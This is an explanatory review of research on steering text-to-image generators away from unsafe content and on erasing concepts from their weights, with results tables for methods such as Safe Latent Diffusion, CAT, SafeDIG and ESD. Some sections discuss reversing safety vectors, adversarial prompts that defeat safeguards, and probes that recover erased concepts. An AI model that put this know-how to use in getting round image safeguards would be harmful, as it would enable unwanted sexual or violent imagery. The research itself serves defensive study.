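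By the same logic, c captures anything else that the images share and the prompt omits. Most faces in CelebA, a collection of real face photographs, are in the centre of the frame, and the vectors that the team trained on it picked up the centring too.

Li and colleagues used 1,000 generated images per concept in their main tests, although about 200 were enough. They learned one vector for all denoising steps because Kwon and colleagues had found that directions in h-space change little between steps. Using one vector seems to work more widely, since *SHIFT* (2026) reports that a shared vector erases concepts about as well as step-specific vectors in a diffusion transformer.

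### A vector for the absence of something

Li and colleagues learned a vector, which they call "anti-sexual", to suppress sexual content. They generated pictures of people with "sexual" as a negative prompt, then removed the negative prompt and trained the vector to reproduce its effect. With a negative prompt, they didn't have to list every opposite of sexual content, of which "dressed" is only one.

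A single vector for "safety" proved hard to train, so the researchers learned one for each kind of unwanted content and added them together. Each additional vector removed more of this content but also lowered picture quality and made the pictures match their prompts less closely. The final version uses only two vectors, anti-sexual and anti-violence.

They tested it on I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a benchmark of real users' prompts introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). It covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each of 26 related keywords, its makers searched a public collection of Stable Diffusion images and saved the prompts used to generate the closest matches, up to 250 per keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

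Because the search matched pictures rather than wording, most of the prompts look innocent. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, yet 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them were inappropriate, according to two image classifiers, Q16, which detects many kinds of inappropriate content, and NudeNet, which detects nudity. A filter that looks for bad words would therefore miss most of the prompts that produce such images. Across 50 versions of one neutral phrase, each naming a different nationality, an average of 35% of the images showed nudity, but the share exceeded 75% for Japan. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of such material in the training data.

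### Guiding away from unsafe text

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, changes the guidance instead of the activations. At each step, the network makes a third prediction, e(unsafe), from a fixed text that lists unwanted content. The rule becomes

e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt) − m × (e(unsafe) − e(no prompt))]

where m holds a separate weight for every number in the prediction. If all these weights are zero, this is ordinary guidance. A weight rises above zero only where e(prompt) − e(unsafe) falls below a threshold, which is meant to confine the correction to the parts of the picture that are heading toward the unwanted content. Most settings also skip the correction during the first few steps so that the composition can form. Another term strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way.

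The method's four settings cut the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 39% to 29% (weak), 19% (medium), 13% (strong) and 9% (maximum). An ordinary negative prompt cut it to 18%, slightly better than the medium setting, but tends to change the whole picture. The lower settings worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports 30%, 26%, 21% and 10%, from weak to maximum.

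### How much the vectors suppressed

Li and colleagues generated five images for each I2P prompt. They tried their two vectors alone, Safe Latent Diffusion alone and the two methods together. The table gives the percentage of images that at least one classifier flagged.

| Category | Plain model | Vectors | Safe Latent Diffusion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 38 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Violence | 44 | 30 | 21 | 16 |
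| Self-harm | 44 | 28 | 19 | 14 |
| Shocking | 51 | 36 | 32 | 25 |
| Hate | 41 | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| All seven categories | 41 | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The vectors cut the overall share by about a third, less than Safe Latent Diffusion did. They also reduced content in categories they weren't specifically trained on, such as self-harm. Combining the two methods helped in most categories, so the vectors must suppress some content that Safe Latent Diffusion misses. But the comparison used Safe Latent Diffusion's medium setting. In the test by Schramowski and colleagues, the strong setting alone lowered the share to 13%, so switching to it might have helped as much as adding the vectors.

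Li and colleagues also learned new vectors for a model that other researchers had retrained to erase nudity, using a method called ESD. The erasure was evidently incomplete, since 18% of the model's images in the sexual category were still flagged. Adding vectors learned for the changed weights lowered that share to 13%.

These percentages are approximate because the classifiers make mistakes. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false-alarm rate is about equal to the 9% left at their maximum setting. If the classifiers flagged 9% of harmless images and missed no harmful ones, the true shares behind 41% and 27% would be about 35% and 20%, and the vectors would have removed 44% of the inappropriate images instead of 34%. However, the classifiers do miss some harmful images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found a nudity detector to be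 only 75–78% accurate across three sets of images.

*ASCG* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure picture quality on harmless prompts and safety on sensitive ones. A method that turns every sensitive request into an unrecognisable image can then score well on both and look safer than it is. On everyday captions, the vectors raised the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, from 14.1 to 16.0. This is a modest loss, but it doesn't measure the quality of pictures from I2P prompts.

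### New prompts and combined vectors

Li and colleagues tested whether a vector learned from one prompt also works with others. They learned "male" and "female" vectors from pictures of people in general, then generated pictures of 36 professions, adding one of the two vectors at random for each picture. They measured gender balance with a deviation ratio, which is 0 for equal numbers of men and women and 1 if everyone has the same gender. The average ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.17. It fell from 0.92 to 0.00 for doctors, but only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers.

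The team made the prompts harder by adding the word "successful", which tends to produce men. The ratio was then 0.23 with the vectors and 0.52 with a method that edits the model's weights word by word. The word-based method had done almost as well as the vectors on the original prompts, but it had no correction for the new word. The vectors depend less on the wording because they act on the picture's representation. In sample pictures, a "running" vector learned from dogs also made cats and people run.

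The vectors also transferred to prompts that explicitly excluded sexual or violent content. Stable Diffusion handles negation badly. When prompts asked for no sexual content, NudeNet still detected some in 43% of the images, and adding the anti-sexual vector reduced this to 26%. For prompts that excluded violence, the anti-violence vector reduced the share of violent images from 46% to 32%.

Vectors learned separately also worked together, at least for gender and age. Adding an age vector didn't weaken the gender vectors, and the average deviation ratio was 0.12 for the combination and 0.17 for gender alone. But the vectors lowered picture quality. Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, report a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 23.6 for these gender vectors and 35.3 for gender and race together, compared with 14.1 for the plain model. Some of the pictures also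 had unrealistic clothes or unclear surroundings.

Their own method also adds constant vectors at the same layer, but it learns them differently. It compares the network's predictions for a neutral prompt and a target prompt on the same unfinished picture, and trains a second vector to keep the result close to the original prompt. It reduced the I2P score to 16% without Safe Latent Diffusion, and from 34% to 17% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. So the 27% that Li and colleagues reported is due more to an early training method than to a limit of h-space.

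Safe Latent Diffusion is still a common baseline, although *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) finds it weak against machine-generated prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Another drawback of fixed vectors is that the program adds them to every picture, even when there is nothing to suppress. In *SAFREE*, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) criticise such methods for not adapting to the prompt. Some later steering methods, including the one that *RASteer* (2026) builds on, subtract a concept direction only to the extent that the activation already contains it.

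### Does the reverse direction do the reverse?

If adding a vector suppresses sexual content, subtracting it might make the model generate that content. Publishing a safety vector could therefore help people produce the images it was meant to prevent.

Reversing a direction for a harmless attribute often reverses its effect, as it did with the smile vector of Kwon and colleagues. The same can happen in language models. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that reversing a sentiment vector had roughly the opposite effect.

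Li and colleagues also learned a "sexual" vector, multiplied it by −1 and compared it with the learned anti-sexual vector on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. The plain model produced flagged images 37% of the time. The negated vector reduced this to 30% and the anti-sexual vector reduced it to 22%, so negation achieved about half the reduction.

The negated vector worked to some extent, so the two vectors evidently have something in common. But they are not exact opposites, and nothing in the training makes them so. Each vector leads away from neutral pictures, one toward sexual content and the other toward pictures that a negative prompt has cleared of it. They would be exact opposites only if the neutral pictures lay on a straight line between the other two groups. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the neutral pictures are at (0, 0), the sexual ones at (4, 2) and the cleared ones at (−3,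 1). Reversing the first vector gives (−4, −2), which is 45 degrees away from the second vector, (−3, 1), so it moves the picture only partly in the right direction.

Li and colleagues offer a related explanation. The vector is trained only for its effect when added, so subtracting it produces activations that training never covered. The vector's length may also matter. They report results only for subtracting it at full strength, and a different multiple might have reduced the gap.

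*Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) found that a model trained toward safe images could still produce some unsafe ones. Its method therefore trains one adapter on safe outputs and another on unsafe outputs, and subtracts the second during generation.

These experiments all measure suppression. Li and colleagues did not report what happens when someone subtracts the anti-sexual vector or adds the sexual one to a harmless prompt. We can't infer the result of subtraction from symmetry, because their own test found the symmetry to be imperfect. It is more plausible that adding the sexual vector would work, because the method trains a vector to supply a concept that the prompt leaves out, and this worked for gender and running. But a vector that works on faces and dogs may fail on content that takes up more of the picture or conflicts with the prompt.

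Schramowski and colleagues do warn that reversing their guidance could give a model that produces mainly inappropriate content, although they did not test this either. Their warning is better supported than the argument about vectors, because changing the sign makes the extra term push toward the unsafe text, much as ordinary guidance pushes toward a prompt. But anyone who can change the sign already controls the program, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 already produces nudity from ordinary prompts. Reversal would matter more in a model that no longer produces the content on request, but neither team tested it in such a model.

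## Steering newer generators away from unsafe images

Z-Image, Infinity and Flux have no h-space, but a program can still change their layers' activations. In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) steered Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, an autoregressive generator, away from six kinds of unsafe content. They doubted that a single straight direction leads from unsafe to safe images. Their method, CAT, can correct different activations in different directions and can be switched off for harmless images.

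### Matched pairs of prompts

The team used pairs of prompts that describe similar scenes, one safe and one unsafe. One pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on someone's elbow, with and without a swastika in the centre. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 2,300 pairs, 100 for each of 23 subcategories covering sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images.

Close matching matters because any other difference between the two groups ends up in the vector, as age did in the glasses vector. If the unsafe prompts described street fights and the safe ones described joggers in a park, steering with the vector would change the setting as well as remove the fight. The setting cancels out when both prompts describe boxers in a ring.

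Chrabąszcz and colleagues checked the matching by calculating the cosine similarity of each pair's text embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and required more than 0.7. The filter seems to have been loose. They report 2,300 pairs both before and after filtering, and one of the published examples scores only 0.684. Another passes with 0.711, though it pairs a person chewing gum with a close-up of severe tooth decay. The "unsafe" label is also very broad. It includes someone who walks into a glass door while looking at a phone, as an example of embarrassment. A single direction for such varied content seems less likely.

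### When both groups have the same mean

The simplest steering method is the difference of means, which Haas and colleagues used on labelled faces. It adds αv to the activations, where v is the average safe activation minus the average unsafe one and α sets the strength. This works perfectly if the safe group is a shifted copy of the unsafe one, but it has no effect if the groups have the same mean, because v is then zero.

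Chrabąszcz and colleagues simulated such a case in two dimensions, with the unsafe activations in a wide oval and the safe ones in a tall oval around the same centre. Four points from each are enough to show the problem:

- Unsafe: (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1).
- Safe: (1, 4), (1, −4), (−1, 4) and (−1, −4).

Both means are (0, 0), so v is also (0, 0), and steering at any strength leaves every unsafe point where it is. Yet the groups are easy to tell apart, because the first coordinate is larger than the second in absolute value for every unsafe point and smaller for every safe point.

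The team also tried Linear-ACT, an earlier method that stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately before shifting it. In the simulation, it squeezed the wide oval into a thin vertical line, while a small neural network learned to reproduce the tall oval. This doesn't prove that the correction has to be non-linear, because two linear maps also move the four unsafe points exactly onto the safe ones. One multiplies the first coordinate by ¼ and the second by 4, and the other is a quarter turn. Another simulation, in which the unsafe group is a crescent and the safe group is a round blob, is better evidence for a non-linear map. A linear map can stretch or rotate a crescent but can't fold it into a blob.

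### A learned map and a gate

CAT replaces the constant vector with a network N that calculates a correction from the activation itself:

T(z) = z + N(z)

N has one hidden layer and starts with an output of zero, so at first the map changes nothing. Training then minimises

|z(safe) − T(z(unsafe))| + λ |z(safe) − T(z(safe))|

The first term moves each unsafe activation toward its safe partner's activation. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the map for moving activations that are already safe.

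During generation, the program averages the activations at a layer over all tokens, calculates the correction for that average, and adds the same correction to every token:

new z = z + α × C × [T(average z) − average z]

The gate C is 1 if the average looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each steered layer has its own gate because unsafe content may become recognisable only in deeper layers.

One kind of gate is a box, which opens if every coordinate lies within the usual range for unsafe examples. Harmless activations may lie in the corners of the box, where there are no unsafe examples, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried an ellipsoid that follows the shape of the unsafe group. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the group's spread in that direction. In the example above, the unsafe points have a standard deviation of 4 in the first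 coordinate and 1 in the second. The squared distance of the unsafe point (4, 1) is 4²/4² + 1²/1² = 2, and that of the safe point (1, 4) is 1²/4² + 4²/1² ≈ 16. A gate that opens when the squared distance is below, for example, 10 would separate the groups even though they have the same mean. A third gate, which uses a straight boundary between the two groups, would fail in this example for the same reason as the difference of the means.

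### Results on Z-Image and Infinity

The team trained each method on 90% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. ShieldGemma 2, an automated classifier, labeled the images from the unsafe prompts as safe or unsafe. To measure damage to harmless pictures, the team generated images from everyday captions and used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption. The table shows the best setting for each method.

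| Method | Z-Image: unsafe images | Z-Image: CLIP score | Infinity: unsafe images | Infinity: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Difference of the means | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| Trained linear map | 8.7% | 0.25 | 3.5% | 0.10 |
| CAT without the penalty | 9.1% | 0.34 | 11.3% | 0.25 |
| CAT with the penalty | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

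Linear-ACT has the lowest unsafe rates, but it also ruins harmless pictures. At one setting on Infinity it produced no unsafe images, though its CLIP score was 0.07, which means it generated little more than noise.

On Z-Image, the difference of the means did almost as well as CAT. The percentages are based on 230 test prompts, so the difference of the means left 22 unsafe images and CAT left 16, a gap that chance could easily produce. CAT had a clearer advantage on Infinity, where it left 11 unsafe images and the difference of the means left 28, with equal CLIP scores. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction cannot solve the problem. Their results support this much more strongly for Infinity than for Z-Image.

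Even on Infinity, CAT's advantage may come from its penalty for moving safe activations rather than from its non-linear map. Without the penalty, CAT left almost as many unsafe images as the difference of the means did, and it damaged harmless pictures more. None of the linear maps in the comparison had this penalty, so a linear map trained with it might have done as well as CAT.

CAT worked best on Z-Image without a gate. The ellipsoid gate left the unsafe rate there at 34.8% with every steering method, probably because it almost never opened. On Infinity, a gate was essential because CAT without one reduced unsafe images to 2.2% but lowered the CLIP score to 0.18. The box gate worked best for CAT on Infinity, although the team had proposed the ellipsoid gate as an improvement on it.

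A straight direction seems more plausible for one kind of content than for six, so the team repeated the test with sexual content only. On Z-Image, the difference of the means left 7.3% of images unsafe, or about three images, and CAT left 4.7%, or about two. On Infinity, the difference of the means left 19.5% unsafe and CAT left 9.8%, but CAT's CLIP score fell to 0.22. The team takes this as evidence that even a single category needs a non-linear correction, but the test is too small to show that.

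### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If different models represent unsafe content in similar ways, a direction found in one should work in another. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues tested this in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) by taking a direction from a language model, which produces only text, and adding it to image generators.

The team ran 1,000 of the safe and unsafe pairs from the CAT dataset through a language model (Llama 3.1, Mistral or Qwen3.5) and took the average difference between their last-layer activations. This safety vector can't be added directly to an image generator's activations, which may have a different number of coordinates and a different scale. The team therefore ran 27,000 harmless texts, such as encyclopedia passages and photo captions, through both the language model and the generator's text encoder. They used only these harmless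 texts to fit a map from each text's vector in the language model to its vector in the text encoder. Finally, they applied the map to the safety vector, adjusted the length of the result and added it to the text encoder's output.

Suppose two harmless texts, measured from the average, lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the language model and at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) in the text encoder. The map is then a quarter turn, and the encoder's vectors are twice as long. A safety vector of (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3) after the turn and (−2, 6) after doubling.

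Poppi and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The strictest is an orthogonal map, which, when the two spaces have the same number of coordinates, can only rotate or reflect. Ridge regression fits a more flexible linear map, and the third kind is a small neural network. The table gives the percentage of images generated from the I2P prompts that at least one of two classifiers flagged, with Llama as the source.

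| Generator | No steering | Own vector | Random vector | Transferred, ridge | Transferred, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-schnell | 30.7 | 8.5 | 28.1 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 28.6 | 9.6 | 29.9 | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 9.1 | 17.1 | 10.5 | 0.2 |

The ridge map worked nearly as well as a vector learned from unsafe prompts in the generator itself. The orthogonal map suppressed unsafe content even more, but sometimes made image quality much worse. On Z-Image-Turbo, it worsened the Fréchet inception distance from 31.7 to 73.5. On Flux.1-schnell, it reduced quality no more than the generator's own vector did.

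The random vectors had little effect on the two Flux models, so the large reductions in unsafe images there must come from the concept direction itself. On Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector cut the unsafe rate by almost half and also made harmless pictures match their captions less closely. Part of any reduction in that model may therefore come from disturbing the text embeddings.

The neural network worked no better than the linear maps, and Poppi and colleagues infer that the safety structure that models share is largely linear. This is compatible with the conclusion about CAT, because the CAT study tested whether the correction inside a model has to vary with the activation, while Poppi and colleagues tested whether a linear map can carry a constant correction between models. The results agree where the two studies overlap, since a constant vector also worked well in Z-Image.

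The transfer was between networks that process text. The text encoders of Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are language models, so it isn't very surprising that another language model represents violence or nudity similarly. The experiment provides less evidence about the layers that generate the image.

Larger source models didn't help. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen gave about the same results as the 9-billion one. Vectors from the larger Llama and Mistral models preserved the pictures better but left more unsafe images. Using a separate vector for each category improved this trade-off when the prompt's category was known. The method also worked on the video generator Wan2.2, where the unsafe rate ranged from about 75% with the vector reversed to about 7% at the strongest setting. For eight public figures and twelve brands, the team shows only sample pictures, in which the person or brand disappears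 and most of the scene stays.

Shared geometry would also let a company take a safety vector from an open language model and transfer it to its own closed-weight generator, using a map fitted on harmless text alone. An outsider would gain much less, because fitting the map and using the vector both require access to the generator's activations. Poppi and colleagues tested only five target models, all with open weights.

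### Where and when to steer

Poppi and colleagues steered only the text encoder, but other teams have had more success steering deeper in the model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared steering the text encoder, the image network, and both. On Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone left 2.2% of images unsafe, steering the image network alone left 35.7%, and steering both left 7.0%, with similar CLIP scores. On Infinity, steering either alone left more than 30% unsafe, and steering both left 4.8%. The team recommends steering both, although steering the text encoder alone worked better on Z-Image. In each part, they steered only the second half of the layers, because steering early layers completely degraded the images.

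In *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, Li and colleagues found that steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 required changing early blocks. They first added random noise to one block at a time. Noise in an early block made the picture unrecognisable, and noise in a late block changed only small details. Noise in a middle block changed the subject, such as a celebrity's face or the swirls in a Van Gogh sky. They therefore calculated their steering vector in block 10 of 24. Adding it to a single block had little effect, so they added it to blocks 3 to 10.

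The choice of blocks mattered in a test on five celebrities, where a face detector scored 0.60 on the original model's pictures. The score fell to 0.02 with the vector in both early and middle blocks. With the vector in only one group, it was 0.32 for early blocks, 0.55 for middle blocks and 0.65 for late blocks. Using a separate vector for each block gave 0.03, so the best directions in neighbouring blocks must be similar. One straight direction was enough, at least for these narrow concepts. It was also enough for nudity on Flux.1, where the nudity detector's score fell from 0.36 to 0.02.

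The vector in that method changes only the text tokens. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared steering at three places in Flux.1-dev. Their method, SafeDIG, steers with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on six of the seven I2P categories, then adapted it to sexual content with a small number of examples. The table gives percentages for all seven categories. In the second column, a prompt counts as unsafe if at least one of its ten images was unsafe.

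| Place | Unsafe images | Prompts with an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.7 | 54.0 |
| Text encoder | 20.5 | 56.0 |
| Middle blocks | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Late blocks | 24.4 | 60.1 |
| Full SafeDIG | 11.5 | 38.0 |

Among fixed locations, steering worked best in the middle blocks. In the late blocks, it reduced sexual images but increased violent ones, from 23.7% to 25.4%. Xue and colleagues suggest that features in the late blocks are too closely tied to textures and other details of the final image. No fixed location, including the middle blocks, reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image, so someone who generated ten images from a prompt and needed only one to be unsafe would have been no less likely to get it.

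The full method does better because it scores possible places to intervene before training and picks one. The score is higher for directions that match the unwanted category and the emerging picture, and lower for interventions that are unstable or need a lot of computation. A version with this selection but without the adapted autoencoder already reduced unsafe images to 16.9%, so much of the gain comes from the choice of place and operation. Even with the full method, more than a third of the prompts still produced an unsafe image.

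These results don't show that one layer is best for all generators. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a usable direction, since the same vector may work a few blocks earlier or on different tokens.

The best direction may also change during generation. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, argue that a fixed vector can't suit both the noisy beginning and the detailed end. At every step they calculate the model's velocity for the user's prompt, for an unwanted concept such as "nude" and for a replacement such as "clothed". They then combine the three:

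new velocity = v(prompt) + α[v(clothed) − v(prompt)] − β[v(nude) − v(prompt)]

This method is close to guidance with a positive and a negative prompt. On Flux.1, it reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 71% to 37% on one set of prompts written to defeat safeguards, and from 56% to 24% on another.

Li and colleagues use the same vector at every step because rectified-flow models follow a nearly straight path from noise to image. Facchiano and colleagues, who recalculate the direction, say that real paths are rarely straight, but they did not compare their method with a fixed steering vector. Both teams did test the erasure method ESD on prompts from the same collection, which allows an indirect comparison. The fixed vector's nudity score was less than half of ESD's (0.057 against 0.127), while the recalculated direction's result was closer to ESD's (37% against 42%). The tests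 differ in too many ways to rank the methods, but they don't suggest that a fixed vector works less well.

### When the unsafe content is in the uploaded picture

Most of these methods look for unsafe content in a prompt. In image editing, the prompt can be harmless, such as a request to add a necklace, while the uploaded picture shows nudity. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how such content reaches the new picture in Flux.1-Kontext, an editing model that puts the tokens of the prompt, the uploaded picture and the new picture into one sequence.

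The team measured attention between these groups of tokens. When Flux.1-dev generates a picture from text, information from the prompt enters mostly in the first three steps. After that, the picture's tokens attend mainly to one another. In editing, the new picture keeps drawing on the uploaded one through most of the steps, and the instruction has less influence. A concept removed from the text's representation can still enter through the uploaded picture.

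Yang and colleagues generated pictures from 854 sexual prompts in I2P and 1,039 prompts designed to get past safeguards. The unprotected model produced nudity in 207 cases from the first set and 449 from the second. The team then uploaded unsafe pictures generated this way to the editing model. The table counts the results that still contained nudity. UCE changes the weights that connect the text to the picture.

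| Method | Generated, I2P | Generated, harder prompts | Edited, I2P | Edited, harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 207 | 449 | 175 | 402 |
| UCE | 53 | 239 | 102 | 397 |
| ESD | 48 | 193 | 94 | 397 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 46 | 220 | 69 | 319 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 40 | 97 | 46 | 151 |

On the harder prompts, ESD prevented more than half of the nude images in generation but almost none in editing, a difference that an evaluation using only text prompts would not have shown.

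The method in the last row checks the emerging picture for unsafe content, so it doesn't depend on whether that content came from the prompt or the upload. It compares each patch with stored patches from unsafe example images, and two such images were enough. It then weakens the flow of information from the prompt and the upload into the matching patches and strengthens the influence of harmless patches around them. It also adds some noise in the early steps. CAT instead averages over the whole picture, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss a small unsafe area.

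The same approach reduced failures to remove blood during editing from 65.9% to 1.1%. However, blood may belong in a medical illustration or a news photograph, and the method cannot identify these cases. Yang and colleagues recommend combining the method with human oversight or a filter that considers context in such cases.

Companies that offer editing services face the same problem. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) reports a test of deployed editing systems with safe and unsafe uploads, three types of instruction and 11 kinds of risk. In most categories, decisions were inconsistent across platforms. The systems responded most strongly to the uploaded picture when it contained sexual content. The test recorded only whether a system allowed or refused an edit, so some allowed edits may have produced harmless pictures.

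## Seven erasure methods under several kinds of test

Anyone running a model can leave out steering, but concept erasure changes the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced an early erasure method, ESD, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* and claimed that it "cannot be circumvented" even by a user who has the weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, using seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion. Their team included developers of ESD and of two other methods in the test. Most of the erased models could still produce the concepts.

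### Training against a name

ESD makes the effect of a negative prompt permanent. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy, so that its noise prediction for the concept's name matches a target:

target = e(no prompt) − η[e(concept) − e(no prompt)]

The frozen copy makes both predictions on the right, and η sets the strength. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the training error as the squared difference between the new prediction and this target. Training needs no photographs because the model generates its own half-finished pictures of the concept.

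In the guidance example from the first section, the model predicted the noise (0.5, 0.2) without a prompt and (0.4, 0.3) with one. At η = 1, the target for the prompted prediction is therefore (0.6, 0.1), on the opposite side of the unprompted prediction from the original (0.4, 0.3). Ordinary guidance then amplifies the reversal. At w = 7, the guided noise is (0.5, 0.2) + 7 × (0.1, −0.1) = (1.2, −0.5), provided that the unprompted prediction has stayed the same. The unedited model gave (−0.2, 0.9).

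Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a goal about probabilities. They want a picture x to become less likely the better it fits the concept c:

P(new)(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) equals P(x | c) × P(c) / P(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients removes P(c), which doesn't depend on the picture, and leaves

new score = score(x) − η[score(x | c) − score(x)]

Replacing the scores with noise predictions gives the target above. The training corrects only the predictions for the concept's name, although the goal covers every picture the model can make, whatever the prompt. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, suspected that ESD therefore suppresses a concept only near its name. They erased "Van Gogh" with ESD and found text vectors far from the name that still produced his style.

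ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and is meant for things people ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net and is meant for nudity, which often appears in pictures whose prompts don't mention it. Its effect is broader, so when Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also weakened other artists' styles.

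### Rewriting the matrices

UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. It replaces the two matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values in each cross-attention layer. Each new matrix W should treat the vector c of an unwanted concept as the old matrix treated some harmless vector c*, such as the one for "art" or for an empty prompt. It should treat the vector p of every concept on a preserve list as before. So W minimises

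Σ |Wc − W(old)c*|² + Σ |Wp − W(old)p|²

where the first sum covers the concepts to erase and the second the concepts to keep. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = W(old) × (Σ c*cᵀ + Σ ppᵀ) × (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute and, according to Kumar and colleagues, can be used on any generator with linear cross-attention projections. They contrast it with MACE, an extension of UCE that can erase up to 100 concepts at once but depends on a diffusion model's denoising schedule and doesn't work on autoregressive models.

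Suppose text vectors have two numbers and the old matrix leaves them unchanged. "Van Gogh" is at (1, 1), "art" at (0, 1), and "Monet", the only concept on the preserve list, at (1, 0). The formula then gives a matrix that turns any vector (x, y) into (x − y, y). "Van Gogh" becomes (0, 1), as intended, and "Monet" stays at (1, 0). But "art" moves to (−1, 1), because it wasn't on the preserve list. The vector (2, 1), which may not correspond to any word, now produces (1, 1), the old output for "Van Gogh". The edit changes which vector produces that output, but not the later parts of the model that turn it into an image.

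RECE, introduced in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), starts with a UCE edit. It then calculates the text vector that comes closest to restoring the old output across all layers, erases that vector too, and repeats. Erasing these vectors without a constraint badly damaged unrelated pictures, so Gong and colleagues added a term that keeps the vectors short, which limits how far each round changes the matrices. On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 nude body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

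The remaining methods in the study are less tied to a name:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It changes the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept.
- The task-vector method, by Pham and colleagues, first trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more readily. It then subtracts the resulting change in the weights, multiplied by a chosen strength, from the original model.
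- STEREO, from Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, alternates between erasing the concept and searching for inputs that bring it back. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once more, steering away from all the inputs it has collected and toward an "anchor" concept that protects harmless content.

Pham and colleagues tested task vectors thoroughly on a very small model, which drew handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 in two ways, then tried every prompt on a series of increasingly fine grids, a search too large to run on Stable Diffusion. When they only retrained the model to draw other digits in response to the prompt for 0, other prompts still produced a 0 with high probability. When they instead subtracted the task vector, that probability was lower throughout.

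### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues point out that diffusion models produce coherent pictures even from random strings of letters. So if an erased model draws a landscape when asked for a dog, this shows only that the prompt no longer leads to a dog, not that the model can no longer draw dogs.

They distinguish two ways this can happen. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the concept's name steers the denoising process elsewhere, but the model remains as likely as before to draw the concept if another input leads to it. In *destruction-based removal*, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. The name still steers the process toward where the concept used to be, and the process ends at the nearest thing the model can still draw. Only destruction would meet the standard of Rusanovsky and colleagues, who count a concept as forgotten if no means brings it back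 with reasonable likelihood.

Avoidance may be enough for a company that only lets users prompt its model. Once the weights are public, it only stops people who don't try other ways to produce the blocked content.

### What the team tested

Lu and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Ten were objects: a springer spaniel, an airliner, a garbage truck, a parachute, a cassette player, a chainsaw, a tench, a French horn, a golf ball and a church. Objects have the advantage that standard classifiers recognise them well. The other three concepts were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. A developer would not block any of these for safety reasons, except perhaps the styles, and the team leaves abstract concepts such as violence to later work.

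The team's probes ask different questions:

- *Optimised inputs.* Does any input still lead to the concept? One automatic search adjusts a text vector directly, and another looks for words to put in the prompt.
- *A partly masked picture.* Can the erased model fill a hole in a picture of the concept?
- *An unfinished picture.* If the original model carries out the first denoising steps, does the erased model finish the concept or turn it into something else?
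- *Added noise.* Does the concept return when extra randomness at every step lets the process wander away from its usual path?
- *Tracking.* What does the model draw in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger?

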